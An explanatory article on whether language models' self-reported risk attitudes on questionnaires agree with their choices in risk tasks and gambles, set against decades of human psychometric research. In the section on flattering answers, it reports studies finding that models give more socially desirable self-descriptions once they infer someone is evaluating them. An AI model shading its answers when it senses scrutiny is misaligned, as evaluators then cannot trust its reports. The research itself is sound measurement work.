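# Self-reported risk attitudes versus risky choices made by language models

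## What a risk attitude is, and how well statements predict choices in people

A risk attitude is how strongly an agent prefers or avoids uncertain outcomes when their probabilities and sizes are held fixed. Psychologists and economists measure it in two main ways. They ask people about their own traits, attitudes or intentions (a self-report), or they have people choose among options with uncertain payoffs and infer the attitude from the choices (a choice task). Researchers now use both methods on large language models, and the two do not always give the same result.

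A model might rate itself as cautious on a questionnaire, then turn over 20 cards in the Columbia Card Task in a new conversation. In this laboratory game, a player decides how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over when some of them carry a large loss. Even if there is only one loss card, a player who turns over 20 will hit it in 62.5% of games. It is therefore unclear whether the model is cautious or bold.

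The question matters in practice because asking a model about its risk attitude takes much less effort than testing its behavior. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* that practitioners treat a model's self-report as a stand-in for a full behavioral evaluation. Practitioners also write short descriptions such as "be risk-averse", hoping to set behavior across many tasks at once. In both cases, they assume that one disposition underlies what the model says and what it does.

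### Expected value, certainty equivalents and the three attitudes

Whether 20 cards is a bold choice depends on what the other cards pay. Economists assess this using expected value, the average payoff with each outcome weighted by its probability. For example, in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered several language models a gamble that pays 20 tokens with probability 50% and nothing otherwise. Its expected value is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 tokens.

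The researchers had the model choose between that gamble and a sure payment, which they varied from 5 tokens to 15 to find the point at which the model switched. That point is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that an agent finds exactly as good as the gamble. The risk premium expresses this on a common scale, as the expected value minus the certainty equivalent, divided by the expected value.

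- An agent with a certainty equivalent of 7 tokens has a risk premium of (10 − 7) / 10 = 0.3. It is risk-averse, since it gives up three tokens of average payoff to be rid of the uncertainty.
- An agent with a certainty equivalent of 10 has a premium of zero and is risk-neutral.
- An agent that will not part with the gamble for less than 12 has a premium of −0.2 and is risk-seeking.

(Mikaelson and colleagues divide by the spread of the gamble instead of its expected value, so one cannot set their premiums directly beside premiums worked out this way.)

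A certainty equivalent does not perfectly isolate a person's attitude to risk. Someone who has no use for more than ten tokens will also choose the guaranteed option, and so will look risk-averse even if they don't mind uncertainty. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge this and do not try to separate the two explanations for models.

Psychologists and economists also often mean different things by risk. According to Mata, Frey and colleagues in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, risk preference in psychology commonly means a readiness to do things that are rewarding but might end in loss, including drug use and crime. In economics it more often means a readiness to accept higher variance in returns. A questionnaire item about going white-water rafting at high water states no probabilities or payoffs, so it has no expected value. A person who answers "very likely" may enjoy danger or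 may simply think the river is safe. Some of the gap between statements and choices therefore comes from these different definitions.

### What a chat model's answer is

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. (The tokens in the gamble are unrelated.) A chat model is a language model that its developers have trained further to reply as an assistant in a conversation. To produce a reply, a program draws a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This is called sampling, and because it usually involves chance, the same question can get different answers on different runs. The probabilities also depend on all the text so far, called the context. It includes the system prompt, meaning standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation, and whatever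 the user and the model have written. A model therefore has a spread of answers to a question under given conditions, and a single reply is one draw from it.

This matters much more for some models than for others. Mikaelson and colleagues repeated each choice in the 20-token gamble 50 times. The standard deviation of the certainty equivalent was below 0.04 tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, but 0.312 for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 was also sensitive to how the same gamble was laid out. Its certainty equivalent moved by almost 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw all eleven sure amounts together or one at a time, and by 0.95 depending on which option came first. Neither change affected the other three models. A shift of 1.5 tokens changes the risk premium by 0.15.

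If a model's questionnaire answers are still in its context when the card game begins, it may act cautiously because those answers described it as cautious. Kocielnik and colleagues call this priming and avoid it by running the questionnaire and the game in separate sessions. Agreement within one session is weaker evidence of a lasting disposition than agreement across separate sessions.

### How people score on both kinds of measure

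We need a benchmark for how much agreement to expect between stated risk attitudes and risky choices, and psychologists have spent a long time building one for people.

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, had 1,507 healthy adults aged 20 to 36 each spend a day in a laboratory in Basel or Berlin completing 39 measures of risk-taking. Twenty-two came from questionnaires. These included DOSPERT (the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale), on which people rate how likely they are to do risky things in several areas of life, and a scale of sensation seeking, the trait of wanting novel, intense experiences and accepting risks to get them. Nine came from choice tasks, most of them played for real money, including the card task and the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, in which each pump adds money but may burst the balloon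 and lose it. The other eight were reports of real risky activities such as smoking, drinking and gambling.

The researchers then calculated the correlation between every pair of measures. A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1, and zero means there is no linear relationship between people's scores on the two measures. The average correlation between questionnaires and choice tasks was 0.06. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so measures with a correlation of 0.06 share less than half of one percent of their variation.

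The questionnaires agreed with one another better than the tasks did, and they also tracked reports of risky activities better, with a correlation of 0.13 against 0.03 for the tasks. This suggests that the questionnaires were not simply bad. Frey and colleagues also compared the measures without correlations, by ranking all 1,507 people from most to least risk-taking on every measure and averaging the ranks. If the choice tasks had all picked out the same people as risk-takers, those people would have had average ranks near the top. But the average ranks from the tasks looked almost the same as they would if the ranks had been shuffled at random.

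The questionnaires also shared a general factor, a single underlying quantity that explains why many measures tend to rise and fall together, as *g* does for intelligence tests. Frey and colleagues fitted a model that divides the variation in each measure between a general factor of risk preference, called *R*, narrower factors for areas such as health or investment, and an unexplained remainder. *R* accounted for a good part of the variation in several questionnaires and activity reports, but little or none in the choice tasks. When the researchers made their criterion for including a measure twice as strict, 13 of the 39 measures met it, none of them choice tasks. *R* was very stable among 109 people retested after six months, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two occasions.

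People can report a general willingness to take risks, but it leaves most of the variation in their answers unexplained. The questionnaires had an average correlation with one another of only 0.20, partly because they covered topics ranging from impulsivity to ethical risks. The full model explained 31% of the variation across all measures, and the general factor, *R*, accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total. Similar models of intelligence explain around half.

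Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a much larger body of data. Their paper, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled 33 long-running panels covering 358 measures and 579,114 respondents. The table below shows their figures beside those of the 2017 study. In the stability rows, the 2017 figures are plain correlations between two sessions six months apart, while the 2025 figures estimate the share of differences between people that is free of random error.

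| | Frey and colleagues | Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires with one another | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Choice tasks with one another | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Questionnaires with choice tasks | 0.06 | about 0.1 or less |
| Stability of questionnaires | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Stability of choice tasks | 0.46 | 0.25 |

The levels differ, as expected with different measures, but the ordering is the same. The choice tasks in these panels were almost all about money, while the questionnaires covered health, work, sport and much else. This mismatch could have produced the low figure in the third row. Bagaïni and colleagues checked this by treating all the choice tasks as one financial domain, and got comparable results.

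The choice tasks disagree with one another, although all of them supposedly measure the same thing by the same method. Pedroni and colleagues examined this disagreement in *The risk elicitation puzzle* (2017), using data from the same participants in Basel and Berlin. According to Holzmeister and Stefan's *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited* (2020), they compared six ways of eliciting a risk preference and found that people's choices varied substantially from one to the next, even after allowing for measurement error and skill with numbers. The team also modelled the decision process mathematically, because a good model should recover a stable preference if people have one that each task distorts in its own way. Consistency was poor even in the models' parameters, according to the summary on the Basel-Berlin Risk Study's website. People used different strategies in different tasks. For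 example, game-like tasks prompted different strategies from tasks with abstract risks, according to the Max Planck Society's *Risk preference is a relatively stable personality trait*.

Holzmeister and Stefan gave 198 students four standard tasks that measure risk preferences. In one, students collect boxes worth €0.50 each from a set of 100, knowing that a bomb in one of them will wipe out their earnings. In another, they choose one of six lotteries, and in the other two they choose between options in a list of pairs. The students' implied risk preferences were stable in fewer than half of the comparisons between tasks, which is roughly what random choices would produce. But after each task the students also rated how risky their decision had been, and these ratings tracked the risk preferences that the researchers estimated from their choices. This suggests that students generally knew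 when they had taken more risk in one task than in another.

Holzmeister and Stefan conclude that we should be slow to call such people inconsistent, and I think the reasoning behind this is sound however we interpret the ratings. To call two choices inconsistent, a researcher has to assume that the person has one stable preference and that both tasks reveal it. No experiment can test either assumption without relying on the other.

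### Why statements and choices come apart

#### Noisy tasks

One explanation is that choice tasks are poor instruments. Reliability is how consistently a measure ranks people. In its simplest form, it is the variance between people divided by that same variance plus error variance. A measure can therefore be unreliable because it is noisy or because the people taking it hardly differ. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, showed why laboratory tasks are prone to the second problem. Experimenters favor tasks that produce an effect in nearly everyone, and because people behave alike on these tasks, the results are bad at telling one person from another. Their evidence comes from tests of attention and self-control rather than gambles. In the Basel and Berlin data, the choice tasks spread people out about as widely as the questionnaires did, so noise was probably the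 bigger problem there.

Unreliable measures cannot correlate strongly with anything, and a formula gives the size of the effect:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of measure A × reliability of measure B)

If the true correlation between a questionnaire and a choice task is 0.5, and their reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, the researcher will observe a correlation of only about 0.32. This is because measurement error multiplies the true correlation by the square root of 0.8 × 0.5, or about 0.63. The variation that the measures appear to share falls from 25% to 10%. Less reliable measures also require larger samples. Hedge and colleagues calculate that detecting a true correlation of 0.3 takes 84 people with perfectly reliable measures and 239 with two measures of reliability 0.6.

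Measurement noise explains much of the gap between people's stated risk attitudes and their choices, but probably not all of it. With the reliabilities from the 2025 meta-analysis, 0.61 and 0.25, the formula shows that even a perfect relationship between questionnaires and tasks would produce an observed correlation of only 0.39. The observed correlation is about 0.1 at most, and dividing that by 0.39 gives a true correlation of roughly 0.26, which is still low for two measures of the same trait. This is a crude calculation on averages, and the correction can be far off when reliabilities are low. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* reports a small simulation in which corrected estimates of a true correlation of 0.80 ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no real correlation can exceed 1.

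More careful attempts reach the same result, however. Frey and colleagues corrected their correlations pair by pair, and the gap between questionnaires and tasks persisted. Bagaïni and colleagues looked at what distinguishes pairs of measures that agree from pairs that do not. Reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in agreement. Whether the two measures covered the same area of life accounted for 11.2%, and whether they were of the same kind accounted for 7.5%. Because choice tasks are also the unreliable kind of measure, the effects of reliability and kind overlap, and I would not rely heavily on the exact split. Still, these results make it seem unlikely that better versions of the same tasks would eliminate the gap.

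#### Different things under one name

Questionnaires and tasks may measure different things. In *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020) argue that the unreliability of many tasks only partly explains the weak correlation, because some reliable tasks also fail to match self-reports. A task records a response to an unusual stimulus in a tightly structured situation, whereas on a questionnaire people judge their own behavior across many less structured situations. Tasks also tend to measure people's best performance, while questionnaires tend to measure their usual behavior. For example, people with manipulative or narcissistic traits do about as well as others on highly reliable tests of empathy but differ sharply from them in self-reported empathy, apparently because they are able to empathize but not inclined to.

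That example fits risk imperfectly, since there is no best possible performance in a matter of taste. But choice tasks draw on abilities as well as tastes. Comparing lotteries takes arithmetic, and in the Basel and Berlin study, skill with numbers weakly predicted risk-taking in the lotteries but did not predict the general factor. The structure of a task may also outweigh the tendencies people bring to it. Researchers on self-control have the same debate. *Do Rating and Task Measures of Control Abilities Assess the Same Thing?* concludes that ratings and tasks capture different aspects of control and that poor measurement alone does not explain their disagreement.

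#### A lifetime of behavior

A more specific proposal is that people answer questionnaires by recalling their own past, and that a single session of a task such as inflating a virtual balloon cannot reveal as much as decades of choices. In *How people know their risk preference*, Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues (2020) asked 3,493 people in Germany to rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and then say what they had been thinking of. They mostly thought of things they had done. Investments came up 771 times and relationships 760 times, in the form of house purchases, moves, conflicts and separations. Gambling, which most choice tasks resemble, came up only 119 times, and people regretted it more often than any other kind of risk.

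Nine coders then read these notes, which had a median length of ten words, and guessed each writer's rating. Their guesses correlated with the real ratings at 0.27, which is impressive for such short notes. But people wrote the notes after giving their ratings, so they may have been justifying a number they had already chosen rather than deriving it from these memories.

Some outside evidence suggests that self-reports carry real information. Frey and colleagues cite a meta-analysis on impulsivity in which self-reports correlated at about 0.5 with reports from people who knew the respondent, while tasks correlated with those reports at about 0.1. If questionnaires measured only a flattering self-image, friends and relatives would have less reason to agree with it. But people are describing themselves in both questionnaires and activity reports, and Bagaïni and colleagues note that this alone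 could make the two correlate.

I think all of these explanations are partly right. Noise hides some of the relationship, but it is still weak after correcting for noise because a general habit of risk-taking is only one of many influences on a choice in a laboratory game.

### What this means for a low correlation in a model

If a researcher gave a set of models a questionnaire and a card game and found a correlation of 0.1 between the two, the result would be about the same as in people. The researcher could not conclude from this alone that the models are deceptive or that they have no risk attitude to report, since nobody draws either conclusion about the 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin.

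But these explanations do not all apply equally well to language models. Sampling noise is easier to reduce in a model than in a person, because researchers can ask a model the same question hundreds of times in fresh conversations and average the answers. A lack of variation between models may be harder to overcome. Mikaelson and colleagues found that by the GPT-5.6 generation, OpenAI's models of all three sizes had certainty equivalents within half a token of risk neutrality. When models hardly differ, a questionnaire has little variation to predict, and the correlation between stated attitudes and choices across models can be close to zero even if each model answers perfectly consistently.

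The argument that self-reports draw on a lifetime of behavior applies least well to language models. A chat model has not bought a house or left a marriage. It has learned from text by people who have, and its developers have then trained it to describe itself in certain ways, so it is unclear what past conduct, if any, its rating of 3 out of 10 summarizes. When a person's questionnaire answers and card game choices disagree, a psychologist has some grounds for favoring the questionnaire, because it better tracks how much people smoke, drink and gamble. Trusting a model's questionnaire answers would require separately checking them against a record of what the model does in real work.

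## Risk questionnaires given to language models

Most risk questionnaires that researchers give to language models come from human psychology. They differ in how closely their items describe the behavior a researcher wants to predict. A general personality inventory never mentions risk, while an item written for one experiment names the game and the number of rounds.

| Questionnaire | Items | Answers | One item, paraphrased |
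|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five Inventory | 44 | 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree) | I talk a lot |
| Sensation Seeking Scale, Form V | 40 | pick one of two statements | I'd love to climb mountains, or I think climbers are foolish |
| DOSPERT, 2006 version | 30 | 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely) | Learning to skydive |
| General risk question | 1 | 0 to 10 | How willing are you to take risks? |
| Planned-behavior items for the card task | 13 | 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree) | I mean to play cautiously for the next 20 rounds |

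### From broad traits to one named task

The Big Five Inventory measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. To get a risk score from it, Kocielnik and colleagues use a profile that Nicholson and colleagues published in 2005. People who take more risks tend to score high on extraversion and openness and low on the other three traits, so Kocielnik's team adds the extraversion and openness scores and subtracts the other three.

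Marvin Zuckerman's sensation-seeking scale has four parts, covering thrills and adventure, new experiences, loss of inhibition, and boredom. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) uses one of the shorter versions, which averages ratings from 1 to 5 on eight statements. Sensation-seeking items fit language models badly because many of them are about what a person does with their body. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) reports dropping a related inventory for this reason.

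DOSPERT has six items in each of five domains: ethical, health and safety, recreational, social and financial. Half the financial items are about gambling and half are about investment. A companion version asks how risky each activity seems, which helps researchers distinguish people who like risk from people who don't notice it. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave both versions to a small open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) and to several copies they had trained further on choices between gambles. The length of DOSPERT varies between studies. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), a model fills in a 40-item form on behalf of a particular user, and other studies use 50 items, so raw totals from different papers are not comparable.

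The single question about willingness to take risks is the one Arslan's team used in Germany. It is quick, but with only one item a researcher cannot check whether answers to related questions are consistent with each other.

The most specific items come from the Theory of Planned Behavior, which holds that the best predictor of an action is the intention to take that specific action. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, wrote 13 such items for the Columbia Card Task. Four cover whether a strategy is a good idea, three whether others expect it, three whether the model could stick to it, and three whether the model intends to. Each model answers the items once about a loss-averse strategy and once about a gain-seeking one.

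These items avoid some of the problem with asking about skydiving, because a model can actually play the card game. The items about other people's expectations still needed rewriting, because the usual wording refers to people who are important to the respondent, which a model doesn't have. The new wording asks about an outside expectation. Answers to the rewritten items were not very consistent with each other. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as the items in a scale correlate more strongly, averaged only 0.28 for them across 11 models answering under assigned characters, compared with 0.52 for the intention items.

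### Getting a number out of a model

The researcher first writes a system prompt that explains the scale and asks for a single number. The prompt in the planned-behavior study also tells the model to answer as a participant, not to refuse, and not to mention being an AI. These instructions produce usable data, but they also ask the model to play a human, so the score partly reflects the character it is playing.

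Some models object to the question when they aren't required to answer with a number. In their steering study, Kocielnik and colleagues gave OLMo-3-7B a bold personality and asked how it likes to spend a free afternoon. It still began by saying that as an AI it has no free time, which it couldn't have said on a scale from 1 to 7.

The researcher then presents the items, either all together or each in a new conversation so that one answer can't influence the next. Because sampling involves chance, the researcher usually repeats the whole procedure. The planned-behavior study repeated it under all 27 combinations of three system prompts, three random seeds and three temperatures (temperature controls how random the sampling is).

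With an open-weight model, the researcher can read the probability of each rating directly instead of sampling answers. The steering study scores a DOSPERT item as the logarithm of the probability of answering 5, 6 or 7, minus the logarithm of the probability of answering 1, 2 or 3. If those probabilities are 10% and 80%, the score is ln(0.10) − ln(0.80), or about −2.08. This picks up small shifts that sampling could miss, such as when a model that nearly always answers 2 becomes slightly more likely to answer 5. The method fails if the model would start its reply with a word instead of a number. In this study, valid ratings accounted for nearly all of the probability on both questionnaires.

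Before adding up the answers, the researcher flips those to reverse-keyed items, on which agreement indicates less of the trait. For example, agreeing that one is quiet lowers the extraversion score. On a scale from 1 to 5, the flipped answer is 6 minus the original. The Big Five Inventory has 16 reverse-keyed items and DOSPERT has none.

Here is an invented DOSPERT answer sheet with six items and three runs per item:

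| Activity | Domain | Answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting a day's pay on a horse | Financial (gambling) | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Putting a tenth of one's income into a start-up | Financial (investment) | 4, 5, 3 | 4 |
| Keeping a lost wallet | Ethical | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Riding a motorcycle bareheaded | Health and safety | 2, 1, 3 | 2 |
| Learning to skydive | Recreational | 4, 4, 4 | 4 |
| Defending an unpopular view at work | Social | 6, 6, 6 | 6 |

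The financial score is the average of 1 and 4, which is 2.5. Averaging the five domains gives (2.5 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 6) / 5 = 3.1, a little below the midpoint of 4. The model's answers don't show general caution, even though this average looks mildly cautious. They rule out gambling and keeping the wallet, but indicate that the model would be quite willing to start an argument.

If the model tends to give numbers one point too low regardless of the question, its true score would be 4.1, and no one could detect the error from the answer sheet.

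### What models answer on DOSPERT

Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models*, gave a 50-item DOSPERT to 12 models, most of them from 2024. The answers ran from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely), and the researchers reported each score as a percentage of the maximum. The lowest possible score is therefore 20, and a model that answered "not sure" to everything would get 60. These are five of the 12:

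| Model | Total | Social | Recreational | Financial | Health | Ethical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.4 | 64 | 52 | 36 | 20 | 20 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 45.6 | 66 | 66 | 46 | 28 | 22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.0 | 68 | 78 | 60 | 32 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7b | 56.4 | 60 | 74 | 78 | 44 | 26 |
| LLaMA 3.2-3b | 61.2 | 68 | 80 | 80 | 52 | 26 |

Zeng and colleagues call Claude 3.5 Sonnet the most cautious and LLaMA 3.2-3b the most adventurous. "Adventurous" overstates LLaMA's result, since answering "not sure" to every question would produce about the same score as its 61.2. The differences between domains are more striking than those between total scores. All 12 models scored between 20 and 28 on ethical risks, but between 52 and 82 on recreational risks. Six of the models were tested five times, and their totals varied little, with standard deviations between 0.36 and 2.23 points.

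Five of the 12 models gave the lowest possible answer to every ethical item of DOSPERT, so the test could not distinguish between them. The team therefore wrote a longer ethical scale, with some help from language models. It has 106 items, each rated from 1 to 7, and many describe petty offenses, such as talking loudly on the subway. The lowest possible score is 14.3%. GPT-4 Turbo scored 16.2 and the small open-weight model GLM-4-9b scored 39.1, although both had scored 22 on the ethical items of DOSPERT. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to take the new test.

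Some newer models also refuse or evade questions. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, were very volatile on DOSPERT. Some gave a different recommendation for each of several scenarios, or never reached an answer.

A different questionnaire may not distinguish between models at all. The same researchers gave six small models a 13-item scale from financial planning, which includes questions such as whether to take $1,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000 on a game show. All six scored as having average risk tolerance.

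### Assigned roles

Zeng and colleagues also asked models to answer in character, to find out what stereotypes the models had learned. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave riskier answers on DOSPERT as a freelance artist than with no role. As a farmer, it was more cautious about money and recreation but less careful about health. It scored 58.8 as a man and 41.2 as a woman, both above its score of 38.4 with no role, which suggests that telling the model to answer as a human is enough to raise the score.

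On the ethical scale, GPT-4 Turbo scored 15.4 when assigned the role of someone with a doctorate and 43.5 when assigned the role of an artist. Without an assigned role, the eight models that completed the scale scored between 16.2 and 43.1. Changing one line of instruction shifted one model's score by about as much as the gap between the lowest- and highest-scoring models in the study. A ranking of models by their default answers may depend heavily on the role each model adopts when none is specified.

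### Answers that ignore the question

The stable totals in these tests might reflect the models' habit of choosing high or low numbers. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested this on 56 models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.2. They used a 300-item Big Five inventory along with DOSPERT, Zuckerman's scale, the general risk question and most of the other measures from the Basel and Berlin study.

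Their method relies on reverse-keyed items. Let *F* be a respondent's average answer to the ordinary items on a scale from 1 to 5, and *R* the average answer to the reverse-keyed ones before flipping. A trait pushes *F* and *R* in opposite directions, while a preference for high numbers pushes both up. This gives two estimates:

trait = 3 + (*F* − *R*) / 2

bias = (*F* + *R*) / 2 − 3

An outgoing person might average 4 on the ordinary extraversion items and 2 on the reversed ones, which gives a trait score of 4 and a bias of 0. If a model's answers average 4 on both sets, describing it as both talkative and quiet, its trait score is 3, the midpoint, and its bias is 1.

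Among 20,993 people, *F* and *R* correlated at between −0.69 and −0.82 on the five traits, as expected if people read the questions. Among the models, the correlations were between +0.61 and +0.81. Five models gave the same number to every item. Meyer and colleagues calculate that bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the differences between models and 9% to 16% of those between people.

The bias also makes questionnaires look more reliable than they are. On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, including DOSPERT, the models' answers were consistent enough to give a Cronbach's alpha between 0.85 and 0.96, which a psychologist would normally take as evidence of a coherent trait. On scales with equal numbers of regular and reverse-keyed items, this consistency fell to about zero. Changing the order of the answer options did not remove the pattern, nor did showing the model its earlier answers.

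Of the 56 models, 46 were open-weight, many of them small. The ten proprietary models averaged 0.23 on the study's bias index, compared with 0.48 for the open-weight models and 0.09 for the average person. Bias was higher on the risk measures (0.51) than on the personality measures (0.30). The researchers suggest that training data contain more about personality tests than about risk scales. If so, models may answer a well-known personality test more consistently partly because they are familiar with it.

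This result casts doubt on the ranking of models by their DOSPERT totals, because DOSPERT has no reverse-keyed items to detect the bias. The bias does not explain the differences between domains. A model that was only biased toward high numbers would not score 80 on recreation and 26 on ethics, so the models in Zeng's study must have been responding to the content of the items.

### Flattering answers

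The models may have responded partly to how good each answer sounds, which is called social desirability bias. For example, admitting to shoplifting looks bad, while standing up to one's boss over an important issue looks admirable. Reverse-keyed items do not remove this bias, because flattering answers are high on some items and low on others, just as answers reflecting a real trait would be.

Several studies have found social desirability bias in models' personality scores. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) cites work by Salecha and colleagues in which models exaggerated their extraversion and understated their neuroticism. According to *The Personality Trap* (2026), models from several families give more flattering Big Five answers once they can infer that someone is evaluating them.

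A flattering self-description can raise some of a model's risk scores and lower others. In the Nicholson profile, high extraversion, high openness and low neuroticism raise the risk score, while high agreeableness and high conscientiousness lower it. If flattery shifted each trait by half a point in the desirable direction, the first three would add 1.5 points and the other two would subtract 1, so the model would look slightly bolder. The same bias would make it look more cautious on DOSPERT's ethical and health items.

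One way to reduce socially desirable answers is to make the model choose between two statements that sound equally good. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) tested this with a Big Five inventory on nine models. Compared with ordinary ratings, the forced choices greatly reduced socially desirable answers, and they still largely recovered the personality profiles that the researchers had set as the correct answers. This should also work for risk items, but it would require pairing each risky activity with an equally respectable safe one, which may be hard to do for drunk driving.

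### Whether a score has to mean anything

A language model has no income to bet and no body to injure, so its answer about betting on horse races cannot be a true report of its habits. The answer could still be useful if models that rate themselves as more likely to take risks also take more risks with a user's money. For this reason, Kocielnik and colleagues, in the planned-behavior study, think self-reports can help in choosing between models, even though they are often poor guides to what a particular model will do.

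This reply is fair, but it makes the questionnaire's value depend entirely on how well it has predicted behavior. Without an explanation of why a model's answers should correspond to its behavior, a correlation found in one generation of models may not hold in the next.

A bias towards high or low numbers could also make DOSPERT scores correlate with choices in the card task. A higher number means more risk on both, so a model that favors high numbers could look bold without having any attitude to risk. Meyer and colleagues found that this bias was less consistent between questionnaires and tasks than among questionnaires or among tasks, so it may not produce much of a correlation. A researcher could check by asking the model how many cards to leave face down, so that a higher number means less risk.

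## Choices between described gambles

The simplest choice tasks use described gambles, in which the prompt gives every payoff and probability, so the model doesn't need to learn them by trial and error.

### Price lists, ladders and prices

Economists often use a price list, a series of choices in which one option gradually improves until the subject switches to it. Charles Holt and Susan Laury published the best-known version in 2002. Their subjects chose ten times between gamble A, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and gamble B, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payoff was the same for both gambles and rose by ten percentage points from one choice to the next.

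| Row | Chance of the higher payoff | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 |

A risk-neutral person chooses A in the first four rows and B from the fifth row on. Someone who still chooses A in row 6 gives up an average of 51 cents to avoid the risk of getting only 10 cents. The last row tests comprehension, since anyone who understands it would choose $3.85 over $2.00.

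A ladder of sure amounts instead keeps the gamble fixed and varies the alternative. Mikaelson and colleagues use this method, offering a 50% chance of 20 tokens against sure amounts from 5 to 15. In most of their experiments, they ask about each amount in a separate question, with no hint that there are others, because a model shown the whole range might respond to each amount's position within it.

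The quickest method is to ask the model for a price, such as the lowest amount for which it would sell the gamble, because a single answer gives the certainty equivalent. But the model has to produce a number instead of comparing two options, and models do not always rank gambles the same way when pricing them as when choosing between them.

### From a switching point to an attitude

Eleven sure amounts with 50 repetitions each make 550 answers. Mikaelson and colleagues calculate the share of times the model chose the sure payment at each amount, fit an S-shaped curve to the eleven shares, and find the amount where the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, the average result across several ways of asking was 7.57 tokens. That is a risk premium of (10 − 7.57) / 10, or about 24%.

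Economists usually go one step further and translate the premium into a utility function, which gives each payoff a subjective value. A common choice is

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r)

When *r* is zero, every token adds the same value and the agent is risk-neutral. When *r* is positive, each extra token adds less than the one before, so the chance of 20 tokens does not make up for the chance of nothing. A negative *r* describes a risk-seeker. The certainty equivalent *c* has the same utility as the gamble has on average:

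c^(1−r) / (1−r) = 0.5 × 20^(1−r) / (1−r)

Cancelling the common factor and dividing by 20^(1−r) leaves (c/20)^(1−r) = 0.5. Taking logarithms gives

1 − r = ln(0.5) / ln(7.57/20) = −0.693 / −0.972 ≈ 0.71

GPT-4.1 therefore has an *r* of about 0.29, if this is the right utility function for it.

Later OpenAI models moved closer to risk neutrality. The full-size GPT-5.1 had a certainty equivalent of 9.29, and GPT-5.6 had one of 9.49. The smaller versions changed less steadily. The mini model rose from 7.23 in the GPT-4 generation to 10.02 in the next, while the nano model became more cautious, falling from 8.97 at GPT-4 to 7.06 at GPT-5.4. Both ended up close to neutral.

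Mikaelson and colleagues count a certainty equivalent of 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality, although the formula would give an *r* of 0.07, which would suggest slight risk aversion. They probably do so because the ladder has only whole numbers. A risk-neutral model chooses the gamble over 9 tokens and is indifferent at 10. If it takes the sure amount at 10, the fitted curve crosses 50% about halfway between 9 and 10. Choosing the gamble at 10 would instead give it a score of about 10.5. The coarse steps also hide mild risk aversion, since a model whose true certainty equivalent was 9.2 would reject 9, accept 10 and score 9.5 as well.

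### Prospect theory

The function above puts all of an agent's caution into the value of the payoffs. Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992 to describe how people choose, adds two other influences. It treats payoffs as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what the person already has:

v(x) = x^σ for gains

v(x) = −λ(−x)^σ for losses

It also replaces probabilities with decision weights:

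w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1−p)^γ)^(1/γ)

- The exponent σ does the same work as 1 − *r*. A value below 1 makes people cautious about gains. It makes them bolder about losses, because the second thousand dollars lost matters less than the first.
- The multiplier λ is loss aversion. At λ = 2, a loss counts for twice as much as a gain of the same size.
- The exponent γ controls how far weights depart from probabilities. At γ = 1 they are equal. Below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little, which would explain why the same person might buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

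Tversky and Kahneman's typical values for people were 0.88 for σ, 2.25 for λ and 0.61 for γ on gains. With that γ, a 1% chance gets a weight of 5.5% and a 50% chance gets a weight of 42%. Applied to the 20-token gamble, this gives

c = 20 × w(0.5)^(1/σ) = 20 × 0.42^(1/0.88) ≈ 7.5

GPT-4.1 was thus about as cautious on this gamble as the typical person in the theory. With σ at 0.88 and no distortion of probabilities, the typical person's certainty equivalent would be 9.1, so most of that person's caution comes from giving a 50% chance too little weight. In the earlier calculation, however, all of GPT-4.1's caution came from the curve of the utility function. Distinguishing these explanations requires gambles at several probabilities, but Mikaelson's team used only even odds.

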